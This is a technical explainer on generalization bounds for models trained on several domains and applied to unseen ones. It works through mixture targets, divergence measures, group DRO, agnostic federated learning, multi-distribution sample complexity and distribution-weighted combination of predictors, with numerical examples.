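# Generalization bounds for unseen target domains from multiple training domains

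## Training domains, unseen targets and what a bound promises

A generalization bound is a theorem that gives an upper limit on a trained model's error on data outside its training set. Classical bounds assume that the new data come from the same source as the training data. Bounds for unseen domains drop that assumption. They aim to limit the error of a model that learns from several domains, such as reviews of several kinds of product or scans from several hospitals, when it is applied to a domain that differs from all of them.

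As a running example, suppose someone trains a classifier to tell favourable from unfavourable reviews of books, films and kitchen goods, then runs it on reviews of hotels and airlines. *Domain Adaptation with Multiple Sources* (Mansour, Mohri and Rostamizadeh) starts from a similar case, in which labelled reviews exist for films or books but few or none exist for travel. Some of the training carries over to the new domain. *PADA* (Ben-David, Oved and Reichart, 2021) gives the example of an airline passenger who writes "The food was cold and the seats were uncomfortable". Training on restaurant and furniture reviews helps here, because cold food is a restaurant complaint and a bad seat is a furniture complaint. It probably helps less with a complaint about a missed connection.

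The loss in performance varies widely from one target to another. In *Attribution-Guided Masking for Robust Cross-Domain Sentiment Classification*, Harkare, Suresh Babu and Kulkarni (2026) used film reviews, Amazon product reviews, TripAdvisor hotel reviews and tweets, training on three of these domains at a time and testing on the fourth. They measured performance with F1, a score between 0 and 1 that penalizes both misses and false alarms. When they held out the hotel reviews, F1 there differed from F1 on the training domains by 0.017 to 0.032, depending on the training method. When they held out the tweets, the gap was 0.238 to 0.264. With their own method, F1 on the training domains stayed above 0.91 in every case, so a developer could not have predicted the large gap on tweets from that score alone.

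### Domains, predictors and risk

A *domain* is a probability distribution over pairs (x, y) of an input and its label. Here x is the text of a review and y records whether the review is favourable. A *training domain* (also called a "source domain") is one from which the learner has data or a ready-made predictor. The *target domain* is the one on which people will use and judge the resulting predictor. *A theory of learning from different domains* (Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues, 2010) describes a domain as a distribution over inputs and a labelling function that gives the probability of a positive label for each input. Separating the two is useful because either can change while the other stays the same.

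A *predictor* h (often "hypothesis" in the papers) assigns a label or a number to each input. A *loss* L(h(x), y) puts a price on each mistake. The 0–1 loss charges 1 for a wrong label and nothing for a right one; the absolute loss charges |h(x) − y|. The *risk* of h on a domain D is its expected loss there:

$$R_D(h) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\,[L(h(x),y)].$$

Under the 0–1 loss, risk is the error rate, so a classifier that gets 72% of reviews right has a risk of 0.28. A predictor has a separate risk on each domain, and the difficulty is using the risks measured on the training domains to bound the risk on an unseen one.

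The *support* of a domain is the set of inputs to which it gives positive probability. Risk on a domain depends only on the predictor's outputs on inputs in the support. For example, changing h on texts that no book reviewer would ever produce would not change its risk on book reviews.

*Shared labelling* is the assumption that an input has the same label, or the same label probabilities, in every domain. Much of the theory needs this assumption, but whether it holds can depend on what counts as the input. For example, "I was asleep within ten minutes" is praise in a mattress review but criticism in a film review. If the input is that sentence alone, the two domains label it differently and the assumption fails. Adding the product's name to the input restores shared labelling, but then the domains' supports no longer overlap, because no input occurs in both.

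### Three kinds of promise

When a theorem guarantees that a predictor will have low risk on a new domain, it matters a great deal which new domains the guarantee covers and in what sense.

The most demanding kind of guarantee holds *for every target in a stated set*, meaning that a single number B satisfies R_T(h) ≤ B for each domain T in the set. The inequality would still hold if an adversary picked the worst domain in the set after inspecting h. Mansour and colleagues proved such a guarantee for mixtures of the training domains, where each example is drawn from a training domain picked at random with fixed weights. The strength of such a result depends on which domains the set includes. Covering all domains is too much to ask, and Wang, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Extending Rademacher Complexity-Based Generalization Theory to Domain Generalization*, treat the unrestricted problem as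 infeasible and begin by limiting which targets may occur.

A second kind of guarantee holds *for a target drawn at random*. It supposes that some random process generates domains, the training domains and the future ones alike, and it limits the risk on a fresh draw. That can still mean two things. One is a limit on the average risk over new domains. The other, which Dwork, Hu and Shao (2025), in *How Many Domains Suffice for Domain Generalization?*, aim for, is that the error stays below a threshold τ on nearly all new domains:

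$$\Pr_{D}\,[R_D(h) \le \tau] \ge 1-\gamma.$$

The average error across domains can differ greatly from the error on a particular domain. If the domains are hospitals, for example, an average error of 0.25 could mean that every prediction is correct at three quarters of them and wrong at the rest.

The remaining kind of guarantee, studied in domain adaptation, applies to a target for which some data are available. In the theory of Ben-David and colleagues, the error on the target is at most the error on the training domain, plus a distance estimated from unlabelled samples of both domains, plus the combined error of the best single predictor for the two, plus a term for sampling error. Target data also help in practice, even when no target labels are used for training. In *PERL*, Ben-David, Rabinovitz and Reichart (2020) trained a classifier on book reviews, using the pretrained language model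 BERT, and measured 72.1% accuracy on airline reviews. Further pretraining on unlabelled reviews from both domains raised that to 79.5%, and the best version of their own method, which uses the same unlabelled reviews, reached 84.0%.

Anyone who can collect target data should probably do so, but often they can't, because the hospital has not signed up yet or the product does not exist. *Generalizing to Unseen Domains* (Wang, Lan and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes domain generalization from domain adaptation by whether the learner has access to the target during training. For targets nobody has sampled, the theory offers only two kinds of guarantee, one over a stated set of targets and one over random draws of targets.

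The idea of an unknown mixture of training domains and the idea of drawing domains at random have separate histories. Mansour and colleagues began the study of multiple-source adaptation in 2008. They asked how to combine ready-made predictors, one per training domain, into a single predictor that works on an unknown mixture. They were partly motivated by speech recognition, where models were trained on hundreds of gigabytes of recordings that were often no longer available when someone wanted to combine the models. The idea of drawing domains at random goes back to work by Jonathan Baxter in 1997 and 2000. A 2011 conference paper applied it to the problem now called domain generalization, and *Domain Generalization by Marginal Transfer Learning* (Blanchard, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2017) later extended that paper. In the motivating example, each patient is a domain. Pathologists sort the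 cells in a blood sample by drawing boundaries on scatter plots by hand, for dozens of cases a day, and the distribution of cells differs somewhat between patients. Blanchard and colleagues let both the inputs and the labelling vary between domains. Their predictor uses the new patient's unlabelled cells when it makes predictions, but not during training. *Domain Generalization via Invariant Feature Representation* (2013) built on the 2011 work and described the problem in what is now the usual way, with test data from domains that are absent from training.

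### Why the ordinary guarantee does not reach a new domain

The ordinary guarantee starts from n independent examples of a single distribution P. For a fixed predictor with losses between 0 and 1, Hoeffding's inequality limits the chance that the average loss on the sample strays from the true risk by t or more:

$$\Pr\big[\,|\hat R(h) - R_P(h)| \ge t\,\big] \le 2e^{-2nt^2}.$$

With 3,000 test reviews, the chance that a measured error rate is off by three points or more is under 1%. A learner who picks h after looking at the sample needs something stronger, because among many candidates one may fit the sample by luck. The usual repair adds a term for the richness of the class of candidates. One such term is Rademacher complexity, a measure of how well the class can fit labels assigned by coin flips. In the form that Wang and colleagues set out, the following holds with probability at least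 1 − δ for all h in the class H at once:

$$R_P(h) \le \hat R(h) + 2q\,\hat{\mathcal R}_n(H) + O\!\left(\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{n}}\right),$$

where q limits how fast the loss can change as the prediction changes. For the classes people usually study, the additional terms shrink as n grows.

Every quantity in that inequality belongs to P. To get to a target T one has to write

$$R_T(h) - \hat R(h) = \big[R_T(h) - R_P(h)\big] + \big[R_P(h) - \hat R(h)\big].$$

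The ordinary guarantee controls the second bracket. The first doesn't depend on n, so ten million more book reviews would shrink the second bracket to almost nothing and leave the first unchanged. Pooling the reviews of books, films and kitchen goods doesn't help by itself either, because P then becomes the pooled distribution, with each domain weighted by its share of the pool, and travel reviews still come from a different distribution.

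Whole domains can serve as the independent examples if they are random draws, but the sample size is then the number of domains. Suppose a fixed predictor's risk is known exactly on each of three domains. At 95% confidence, Hoeffding's inequality then guarantees only that its average risk over all domains is within 0.78 of its average over those three, on a scale from 0 to 1. Guaranteeing a gap of at most 0.05 with the same inequality takes 738 domains, and few datasets have close to that many.

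### Two distances between domains

The first bracket therefore has to be bounded separately, usually by some distance between the training distribution and the target. Not every plausible distance works. Harkare and colleagues compared the words their classifier relied on in one domain with those it relied on in another, and the correlation between this measure and the actual loss of performance was 0.21 in one version and 0.007 in another. Two distances recur in the proofs.

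The *Rényi divergence* compares distributions through the density ratio P(x)/Q(x), the probability of an input under the target P divided by its probability under a training distribution Q. Mansour, Mohri and Rostamizadeh (2012), in *Multiple Source Adaptation and the Rényi Divergence*, work mostly with its exponential form,

$$d_\alpha(P\,\|\,Q) = \left[\sum_x \frac{P(x)^\alpha}{Q(x)^{\alpha-1}}\right]^{\frac{1}{\alpha-1}},$$

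whose logarithm is the divergence D_α proper. The parameter α is positive, and limits supply the values at α = 1 and α = ∞. At α = 1 the divergence is the familiar Kullback–Leibler divergence. At α = 2, d_α is the density ratio averaged over the target. At α = ∞ it is the largest density ratio anywhere. It equals 1 when the distributions coincide, and it never falls as α rises.

Take a world with just two inputs, a and b. The target is P = (0.5, 0.5) and the training distribution is Q = (0.9, 0.1), so b is rare in training and common in use. Then

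$$d_2 = \frac{0.5^2}{0.9} + \frac{0.5^2}{0.1} \approx 0.28 + 2.5 = 2.78, \qquad d_\infty = \frac{0.5}{0.1} = 5.$$

Nearly all of d_2 comes from b, the input that is rare in training. A predictor that is right on a and wrong on b has risk 0.1 in training and 0.5 on the target, a ratio equal to d_∞ = 5. If the two domains share the same labelling, no predictor's target risk can exceed five times its training risk, because P(x) ≤ d_∞ Q(x) for every x and therefore R_P(h) ≤ d_∞ R_Q(h). Swapping the target and training distributions lowers d_2 to 1.64 and d_∞ to 1.8, because overrepresenting a rare target input in training raises these values much less than underrepresenting a common one.

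If the target gives any probability to an input outside the training support, the ratio there is infinite, and so is d_α for every α ≥ 1. *Algorithms and Theory for Multiple-Source Adaptation* (2018) applies the same formula to pairs (x, y) instead of inputs, so the distance also reflects changes in labelling. The restriction that Wang and colleagues place on targets in their 2026 paper is a cap on d_2, measured from the average domain.

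The *H-divergence* asks a narrower question: how well can a given class H of classifiers tell two domains apart? Ben-David and colleagues define it in their 2010 theory as

$$d_H(P,Q) = 2\sup_{h\in H}\big|\Pr_P[h(x)=1] - \Pr_Q[h(x)=1]\big|.$$

In the two-input world, a classifier that outputs 1 only on b does so half the time on P and a tenth of the time on Q, so the divergence is 2 × (0.5 − 0.1) = 0.8 when H contains all possible classifiers. The divergence is 0 if H contains only the classifier that always outputs 1 and the one that never does.

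Restricting the distance to a class makes it possible to estimate from samples. No finite sample gives an accurate estimate of the largest difference over all sets of inputs, at least for arbitrary distributions. Unlabelled samples are enough if the class has finite VC dimension (the size of the largest set of points that the class can label in every possible way). The estimate comes from labelling the training inputs 0 and the target inputs 1, then finding the classifier in H that best separates them. If that classifier errs on 10% of one sample and 20% of the other, the estimate is 2 × (1 − 0.1 − 0.2) = 1.4. On Amazon reviews, Ben-David and colleagues found that an approximation of this kind tracked the accuracy lost by training on one product category and testing on another. Their bound uses a slightly larger class, the sets of inputs on which two classifiers in H disagree, because an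 error is a disagreement between a predictor and the truth.

The H-divergence can be small when d_α is infinite. If training contains only a, and the target is 99% a and 1% b, the H-divergence is at most 0.02, while d_2 and d_∞ are infinite. Bounds add the H-divergence to the training risk but multiply the training risk by d_α. For a predictor with zero training risk, the multiplicative bound is therefore zero at any finite d_α, while the additive bound still includes the H-divergence.

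Both formulas contain the target, so nobody can evaluate them for a target that hasn't been sampled. In a guarantee for unseen domains, the distance therefore defines the stated set. The bound holds for every target within a certain distance of the training domains, and we have to assume that the next target lies that close.

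## Targets that are mixtures of the training domains

Let D_1, …, D_k be the training domains, and let λ_1, …, λ_k be weights that are at least 0 and add up to 1. The mixture with these weights is

$$D_\lambda = \lambda_1 D_1 + \dots + \lambda_k D_k.$$

Drawing an example from D_λ means picking domain i with probability λ_i, then drawing an input and its label from D_i. The *convex hull* of the training domains is the set of all such mixtures. It includes each training domain, since one weight can be 1 and the rest 0. If the training domains are reviews of books, films and kitchen goods, the hull covers the reviews on any website that sells only these goods, in any proportions, as long as its customers write and judge like those in the training data.

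### The risk on a mixture is an average

Risk is an expected loss, and the expectation over a two-step draw splits along the steps. For any predictor h,

$$R_{D_\lambda}(h) = \sum_{i=1}^k \lambda_i\, \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D_i}[L(h(x),y)] = \sum_{i=1}^k \lambda_i R_{D_i}(h) \le \max_i R_{D_i}(h).$$

Suppose a classifier errs on 2% of book reviews and 10% of film reviews. On a website where 30% of the reviews are about books and 70% are about films, its risk is 0.3 × 2% + 0.7 × 10% = 7.6%. The risk is between 2% and 10% for any proportions, so 10% is an upper bound even when the proportions are unknown. This bound can't be lowered without restricting the proportions, because the target might consist entirely of film reviews. If film reviews make up at most half of the target, the bound drops to 6%.

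The worst mixture is therefore always a single training domain. Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2021), in *An Online Learning Approach to Interpolation and Extrapolation in Domain Generalization*, state that minimizing the highest risk over the infinitely many mixtures is equivalent to minimizing the highest risk over the k training domains. The inequality requires non-negative weights, because a sum with negative weights can exceed the highest training-domain risk.

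The derivation does not assume that the domains share a labelling function. Each domain keeps its own labels in the mixture, so the risks on the individual domains already account for any conflict. For example, "I was asleep within ten minutes" is positive in a mattress review and negative in a film review. If a predictor labels it positive in both, its risk on film reviews includes that mistake.

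In practice the training risks are estimated from samples, but this loosens the bound only slightly. Suppose a finished classifier is tested on 2,000 held-out reviews from each of three domains. Hoeffding's inequality, with the permitted 5% chance of failure divided among the three, puts every true risk at most √(ln 60 / 4000) ≈ 3.2 points above its measured value. If the highest measured risk is 10%, the risk on every mixture is at most 13.2%, with 95% confidence. Three domains are enough here, while a guarantee based on randomly drawn domains would need hundreds, because this guarantee covers a much smaller set of targets.

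### What a low pooled error allows

Developers often report a single error rate for all their data together. Let P be the pool, in which domain i has share w_i. The pooled risk is itself an average, Σ w_j R_{D_j}(h), and none of its terms is negative, so it is at least w_i R_{D_i}(h). Hence

$$R_{D_i}(h) \le \frac{R_P(h)}{w_i}.$$

A pooled error of 1% thus allows an error of 50% on a domain with a 2% share. For example, 10,000 test reviews would include 100 mistakes and 200 reviews of kitchen goods, and all 100 mistakes could be on those 200 reviews. By the same argument, the risk on a target with weights λ is at most the pooled risk times the largest ratio λ_i/w_i.

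Ordinary training can produce errors nearly this concentrated. In *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) built the Waterbirds dataset by placing photographs of birds on new backgrounds. Most waterbirds appear over water and most landbirds over land, and only 56 of the 4,795 training images show a waterbird on land. A network trained on the pooled images classified 97.3% of test images correctly on average, but only 60.0% in the worst of the four combinations of bird and background. On CelebA, a set of celebrity portraits in which the task was to recognize blond hair, the two figures were 94.8% and 41.1%. The smallest group in CelebA, blond men, supplied 1,387 of 162,770 training examples. The 1/w rule gives no useful limit for groups this small, because an average error of 2.7% divided by a share of 1.2% is more than 100%.

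### Worst-case training

If the highest risk over the training domains is what limits the risk on an unknown mixture, the natural thing is to minimize it directly:

$$\min_{h\in H}\max_{\lambda}\sum_i \lambda_i R_{D_i}(h) = \min_{h\in H}\max_i R_{D_i}(h).$$

Mohri, Sivek and Suresh (2019), in *Agnostic Federated Learning*, arrived at this objective from federated learning, where a central server trains a model on data spread over many clients, such as phones. Standard training weights each client by its number of examples. But whether a phone takes part depends on factors such as whether it is charging, so the training data may differ considerably from the data of the population that will use the model. In their example, the data come mainly from expensive phones, and 70% of the owners of those phones are technical users, who are a small minority of the whole population. Their *agnostic*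 loss is the maximum of the mixture's loss over a chosen set Λ of mixture weights, which may include all possible weights.

They also showed that training on the pool can be worse in this respect no matter how much data there is. For example, a single input might always have label 1 in one domain and have label 0 or 1 with equal probability in the other. The predictor outputs a probability for label 1, and its cross-entropy loss is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the actual label. Training on an equal pool of the two domains gives an output of 3/4, with a loss of 0.29 on the predictable domain and 0.84 on the random one. Worst-case training gives an output of 1/2 and a loss of 0.69 on both.

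Their algorithm, Stochastic-AFL, updates the model and the domain weights together. At each step it

- estimates the gradients from a few sampled examples;
- moves the model's parameters so as to reduce the weighted loss;
- raises each domain's weight in proportion to the loss there, then moves the weights to the nearest valid ones in Λ.

The algorithm returns the average of the parameters over all T steps. If the loss is convex in the parameters and the gradients are bounded, the expected gap between the returned model's worst training loss and the lowest achievable one shrinks like 1/√T.

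The accompanying generalization bound covers all predictors and all mixtures at once. Let n_i be the number of examples from domain i, n their total, and M the largest possible loss. With probability at least 1 − δ, for every h in H and every λ in Λ,

$$R_{D_\lambda}(h) \le \hat R_\lambda(h) + 2\mathcal R(\lambda) + M\rho + M\sqrt{\frac{s(\lambda)}{2n}\ln\frac{N_\rho}{\delta}}, \qquad s(\lambda) = n\sum_i\frac{\lambda_i^2}{n_i}.$$

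Here R̂_λ is the weighted average of the training losses, 𝓡(λ) is a weighted version of Rademacher complexity, and N_ρ is the number of mixtures needed for every λ in Λ to be within distance ρ of at least one of them. The new quantity is the *skewness* s, which equals 1 when the target's weights match the domains' shares of the training sample. In that case the bound reduces to the ordinary one. When all the weight is on domain i, s equals n/n_i, so the last term is as large as if the learner had only the n_i examples from that domain.

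The smallest domain therefore limits how tight the bound can be. In one of Mohri and colleagues' experiments, on census records, 413 of 32,561 people had a doctorate, so the skewness could reach 79. *Communication-Efficient Agnostic Federated Averaging* (2021) points out that the bound is loose when every phone is its own domain, since a phone typically holds only a few hundred examples. Mohri and colleagues suggest treating clusters of clients as the domains instead. The bound then covers fewer mixtures, because the clients within each cluster keep fixed proportions.

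Sagawa and colleagues applied the same objective to large neural networks, under the name *group distributionally robust optimization*, or group DRO. They formed groups by splitting one dataset by label and by a feature that ought not to matter, such as the background of a bird photograph. The split determines which targets are in the hull. If the only two groups were "water backgrounds" and "land backgrounds", every mixture would have the same share of waterbirds among the land images. With four groups, one for each combination of bird type and background, that share can take any value, so the guarantee also covers a target where waterbirds usually stand on land.

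Their algorithm picks a group at random, draws an example from it, multiplies the group's weight by the exponential of the loss times a step size, and rescales the weights to add up to 1. It then takes a gradient step scaled by the group's weight. For convex losses, the expected excess of the worst-group risk over the best achievable value is at most

$$2k\sqrt{\frac{10\,(B_\Theta^2B_\nabla^2+B_\ell^2\ln k)}{T}}$$

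after T steps, where the constants B limit the size of the parameters, the slope of the loss and the loss itself. Reaching an excess of ε by this bound takes on the order of k² ln k/ε² steps, each of which uses one example. Later methods do better. According to *Group Distributionally Robust Optimization with Flexible Sample Queries* (2025), the best of them need about k ln k/ε² examples, and no method can need fewer than the order of k/ε².

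Neural networks do not have convex losses, and at first group DRO barely helped them. A large network can fit every training example, so its training loss is close to zero on every group and group DRO has no worst group to improve. On CelebA, worst-group accuracy was 41.1% with both ordinary training and group DRO. Sagawa and colleagues then kept the networks from fitting the training set perfectly. With a penalty on large parameters a thousand times the usual one, worst-group accuracy on CelebA rose to 86.7% for group DRO and fell to 37.8% for ordinary training.

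Small groups still generalized worse, even with a strong penalty. Test accuracy on Waterbirds was 15.4 points below training accuracy in the smallest group and 1.0 point below in the largest. Adding C/√n_i to each group's training loss, with C chosen by trial, raised worst-group accuracy from 84.6% to 90.5%. This correction has the same form as the sampling term in the federated bound when all the weight is on one domain.

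A simpler alternative to moving weights is to give every group equal weight, which amounts to training for one particular mixture. In the same paper, this worked nearly as well as group DRO on Waterbirds (88.0% against 91.4% in the worst group) but failed on MultiNLI, where the task is to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Worst-group accuracy there was 64.8%, compared with 66.4% for ordinary training and 77.7% for group DRO. For convex losses, some fixed weights do lead to the worst-case solution, but finding them requires solving the worst-case problem. For other losses, such weights may not exist.

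### How many examples it takes

The study of how much data worst-case training needs goes by the name of *multi-distribution learning*. The learner may draw examples from any of the k domains, deciding as it goes, and must return a predictor with

$$\max_i R_{D_i}(h) \le \mathrm{OPT}+\varepsilon, \qquad \mathrm{OPT}=\min_{h'\in H}\max_i R_{D_i}(h').$$

By the averaging identity, the same bound then holds on the whole hull. However, the bound is relative to OPT. If every predictor in H has a risk of at least 30% on some domain, then OPT is at least 30%, and more data won't lower it.

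If H has VC dimension d, learning a single domain to within ε takes d/ε² examples, ignoring constants and logarithms. Drawing that many from each of k domains takes dk/ε², but the best possible total is much smaller, (d + k)/ε². When Awasthi, Haghtalab and Zhao posed the problem in *The Sample Complexity of Multi-Distribution Learning for VC Classes* (2023), it was known that no algorithm could use fewer examples than this, but the known algorithms needed more. *Optimal Multi-Distribution Learning* (Zhang, Zhan and colleagues, 2023; presented at the Conference on Learning Theory in 2024) closed the gap up to logarithms. Peng's *The sample complexity of multi-distribution learning* (2023) independently reached nearly the same rate. With d = 1,000, k = 50 and ε = 0.05, these formulas give 400,000 examples for one domain, 420,000 for all fifty learned together, and 20 million for fifty separate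 samples.

The algorithm of Zhang and colleagues uses fewer examples by drawing them only where they are needed. In each round, it fits a predictor to the current weighted mixture, estimates the predictor's loss on each domain and increases the weights of the domains where the loss is high. The number of examples it draws from a domain for fitting grows with the highest weight that domain has ever had. The hard part of the proof is showing that the sum of these highest weights over all domains stays below a power of a logarithm, even though the weights keep changing.

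A learner with a fixed dataset can't choose where to draw more samples. *Sample-Adaptivity Tradeoff in On-Demand Sampling* (Haghtalab, Montasser and Qiao, 2025) gives dk/ε² as the best known number of samples when the learner must decide all sample sizes in advance, and shows that roughly √k rounds of sampling are enough to reduce it to (d + k)/ε². The paper explains that rounds are needed because domains can differ in difficulty, and the learner must take a small sample from each to find out which are easy before it can decide where to draw more. Hospitals that pool existing records have no second round, so dk/ε² is probably the relevant figure for them.

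The algorithm returns a *randomized* predictor, which picks one of many classifiers at random, and the theorem bounds only the risk averaged over that choice. *Derandomizing Multi-Distribution Learning* (Larsen, Montasser and Zhivotovskiy, 2024) gives an example of how much this matters. Each of k domains contains a single input with label 1, and each of k classifiers is wrong on exactly one of these inputs. Picking a classifier at random for every prediction gives a risk of 1/k on every domain, but picking one and deploying it gives a risk of 1 on some domain.

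Zhang and colleagues proved that learning a single classifier from H can require far more data, in some cases dk/ε² examples. If domains may label the same input differently, Larsen and colleagues show that no efficient algorithm can always find a good enough fixed predictor, even from outside H, assuming a standard conjecture in complexity theory. If the domains share the same labelling and there are finitely many possible inputs, they can convert the randomized predictor into a fixed one with about k/ε² extra examples. The basic idea is to choose a classifier at random once for each input and keep its answer, so that bad luck on some inputs tends to cancel good luck on others. Shared labelling therefore matters for computing a good fixed predictor, even though the averaging identity does not need it.

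The newest result concerns noisy labels. Suppose all domains share the same best classifier, which belongs to H, and each label disagrees with it with a probability safely below one half. For a single domain, this assumption cuts the cost from d/ε² to d/ε. One would hope for (d + k)/ε with k domains, but Hanashiro, Shetty and Jaillet (2026), in *Is Multi-Distribution Learning as Easy as PAC Learning*, prove that at a constant noise level the cost is at least of the order

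$$\frac{d}{\varepsilon}+k\cdot\min\left\{\frac{1}{\varepsilon^2},\frac{d}{\varepsilon}\right\}.$$

For d = 1,000, k = 50 and ε = 0.01, this is 600,000 examples instead of the hoped-for 105,000. The learner needs the extra examples to find out on which domains its classifier is already good enough. Telling a noise rate of 25% from an error rate of 26% takes about 1/ε² examples per domain. The lower bound holds even if the learner may use a different classifier for each domain. *Learning Distributions from Multiple Data Providers* (July 2026) still lists the 2024 rates as nearly optimal for the general problem.

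### The price on easy domains

Lowering the highest risk usually raises some of the others. In the example with a single input, worst-case training reduced the loss on the random domain from 0.84 to 0.69 and raised it on the predictable one from 0.29 to 0.69. Sagawa and colleagues found a much better trade in their experiments. After they tuned both methods, the accuracies in per cent were:

| Dataset | Average, ordinary training | Average, group DRO | Worst group, ordinary training | Worst group, group DRO |
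|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 97.0 | 93.5 | 63.7 | 91.4 |
| CelebA | 94.9 | 92.9 | 47.8 | 88.9 |
| MultiNLI | 82.8 | 81.4 | 66.4 | 77.7 |

*Agnostic Federated Learning* reports a less favorable trade-off. On the census records, where the task was to predict whether someone earns more than $50,000, worst-case training raised accuracy for people with doctorates from 69.6% to 71.5% and lowered it for everyone else from 82.2% to 80.2%. By the averaging identity, the gain of 1.92 points outweighs the loss of 2.04 only if people with doctorates make up more than 51.5% of the target, and they made up 1.3% of the training data.

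A language model trained on documents and conversations gave a similar result. Its perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts the next word, fell from 97.0 to 86.3 on documents and rose from 62.5 to 78.5 on conversations. The logarithm of perplexity is an expected loss per word, so the identity applies to it, and the worst-case model has lower perplexity on a mixture only when documents supply more than about two thirds of the words. This trade-off isn't inevitable, however. On images of clothing, accuracy on shirts, the hardest class, rose from 71.2% to 74.5%, and overall accuracy did not fall.

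Training on the pooled data makes sense when one is confident that the target resembles the pool. Worst-case training makes more sense when the target's mixture weights could be almost anything, or when failure on one group is unacceptable however small the group. A middle course is to restrict Λ to plausible weights, which Mohri and colleagues' bound permits.

Rosenfeld and colleagues argue that worst-case analysis is often too conservative, because nobody chooses real targets to be as hard as possible. They study a repeated game in which a new mixture arrives each round and the learner may retrain after seeing it. The learner's *regret* is its total loss minus that of the best single predictor in hindsight. For strongly convex losses, they prove that minimizing the average loss on everything seen so far achieves the best possible worst-case regret. Ordinary training may therefore be good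 enough for a system that keeps receiving labelled data from its targets, an advantage that a model trained only once lacks.

### Targets that only resemble mixtures

All of this depends on the target lying in the hull, and a target can be outside the hull even when it seems to lie between the training domains. Suppose the inputs are numbers, normally distributed with variance 1 in both training domains, with mean 0 in one and mean 1 in the other. A mixture that gives weight λ to the second domain has mean λ and variance 1 + λ(1 − λ), which is above 1 for every proper mixture. A target with mean 0.5 and variance 1 is therefore outside the hull, because the only mixture with mean 0.5 has variance 1.25.

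Chen, Si and colleagues (2025), in *Moment Alignment*, assume that the target is a mixture of the training domains. They argue that this "generally holds", giving normally distributed training domains as a simple case, because a mixture of sufficiently many normal distributions can approximate any smooth distribution. That approximation works when the means and variances of the components can be chosen to suit the target, but the training domains are fixed, and there are often only three or four of them. A mixture of two or more different normal distributions is never normal, so when the training domains are normal, a normal target that differs from all of them cannot be a mixture of them.

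How much this matters depends on how far apart the training means are. In the example above, the density ratio between the target and the equal mixture never exceeds 1.14, so under shared labelling the target's risk is at most 1.14 times the mixture's. With training means of 0 and 10 and a target mean of 5, the ratio reaches about 268,000, and the bound is useless.

Labels can also take a target out of the hull. Suppose the texts on a new website are an exact mixture, 30% like the book reviews and 70% like the film reviews, but the website labels lukewarm reviews as favourable and the training data did not. The pairs of input and label are then not a mixture, even though the inputs are, so the identity doesn't give the risk. If every label were reversed, the classifier with a risk of 7.6% on the true mixture would have a risk of 92.4%. Unlabelled text from the website would not reveal the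 difference, however much of it there was. A mixture of inputs is enough if all the training domains and the target share one labelling, but this can't be checked without labels from the target.

Mixing distributions is different from blending data points. Suppose one hospital treats only five-year-olds and another only sixty-year-olds. A mixture can only contain inputs that occur in at least one training domain, so a hospital for thirty-year-olds is outside the hull, although 30 lies between 5 and 60. Rosenfeld and colleagues mention direct interpolation between two samples as another possible definition, but doubt that it would mean much for complex data such as images.

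The same applies to the airline passenger's review, which complained of cold food and uncomfortable seats in one sentence. A mixture of restaurant and furniture reviews contains both kinds of complaint, but in separate reviews. If a review that combines them could not occur in either training domain, then a domain that contains such reviews is not a mixture of the two, even though each kind of complaint appears in one of them.

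## Combining one predictor per domain with distribution weights

Worst-case training requires labelled examples from every training domain. In 2008, Mansour and colleagues considered a learner without labelled examples. For each of k training domains, the learner is given the distribution of the inputs and a predictor h_i whose risk on that domain is at most ε. The target is a mixture of the training domains with unknown weights λ. The learner must combine h_1, …, h_k into one predictor that has low risk on the target.

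D_i(x) is the probability of input x in domain i, which in practice the learner has to estimate from unlabelled inputs. A single function f gives the correct output for every input in every domain, so shared labelling holds. The loss has to be continuous, at most some constant M, and *convex* in the prediction, meaning that the loss of an average of several predictions is at most the average of their losses. The absolute loss and the squared loss both meet these conditions if the outputs are bounded.

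Combining the predictors is hard because each h_i has a guarantee only on its own domain. A predictor with a risk of 2% on book reviews could have any risk on reviews of kitchen goods. The target may be any single training domain, so the combined predictor has to do well on each of them, even though only one of the k predictors has a guarantee there.

### Why a learner might hold only predictors

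Pooling the training data may be impossible because the original data no longer exist, as with the speech recordings behind the 2008 paper. Even where the data survive, training on all of them together can require too much computation for some algorithms. Mansour and colleagues also pointed out that someone must choose the proportions in which to pool the data, and that it was unclear how to get a low error on every mixture from pooled data. Worst-case training now does this, so that last reason is much weaker.

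Privacy is probably a more common reason today. A hospital may be able to share a model when it can't share its patients' records. *Algorithms and Theory for Multiple-Source Adaptation* mentions privacy and storage limits, and gives the example of someone who has separate predictors for reviews of televisions, laptops and CD players and wants one for electronics in general. Cortes, Mohri and Zhong (2026), in *A Theoretical Framework for Modular Learning of Robust Generative Models*, expect that privacy rules and publishers' paywalls could close off whole domains of text. Models trained by the owners of the data might then be the only way to use it. They add that updates require less training when models are combined, since a new domain requires only one new model and a new combiner.

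### Why fixed weights fail

Mansour and colleagues gave a small example in which combining predictors by averaging their outputs with fixed weights, w_1h_1(x) + … + w_kh_k(x), fails completely.

There are two inputs, a and b. One domain contains only a and the other only b. The correct output is 1 on a and 0 on b. The first domain's predictor always outputs 1, and the second domain's predictor always outputs 0, so each is perfect on its own domain. An average that gives weight w to the first predictor outputs w on both inputs. Its absolute loss is 1 − w on a and w on b. On the equal mixture of the two domains, its risk is therefore

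$$\tfrac12(1-w)+\tfrac12 w=\tfrac12,$$

whatever w is. The learner started with two perfect predictors and ended up with one that does no better than always answering 1/2.

Changing the loss doesn't help. *Algorithms and Theory for Multiple-Source Adaptation* shows that the squared loss in this example is at least 1/4. With the cross-entropy loss and k domains, each containing one input with its own label, every fixed-weight average has a loss of at least ln k on some mixture. For ten domains, this bound is about 2.3, the same as the loss from giving each of the ten labels a probability of 1/10.

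The two predictors are reliable on different inputs, but a fixed-weight average gives each predictor the same weight on every input. Doing better requires weights that vary with the input.

### Weights that depend on the input

The *distribution-weighted combination* gives each predictor more weight on inputs that are more probable in its domain. For weights z_1, …, z_k that are at least 0 and add up to 1,

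$$h_z(x)=\sum_{i=1}^k\frac{z_iD_i(x)}{\sum_{j=1}^k z_jD_j(x)}\,h_i(x).$$

If we pick a domain at random with probabilities z and then draw x from it, the fraction is, by Bayes' rule, the probability that x came from domain i. The combined prediction is thus the average of the domain predictors' outputs, weighted by these probabilities.

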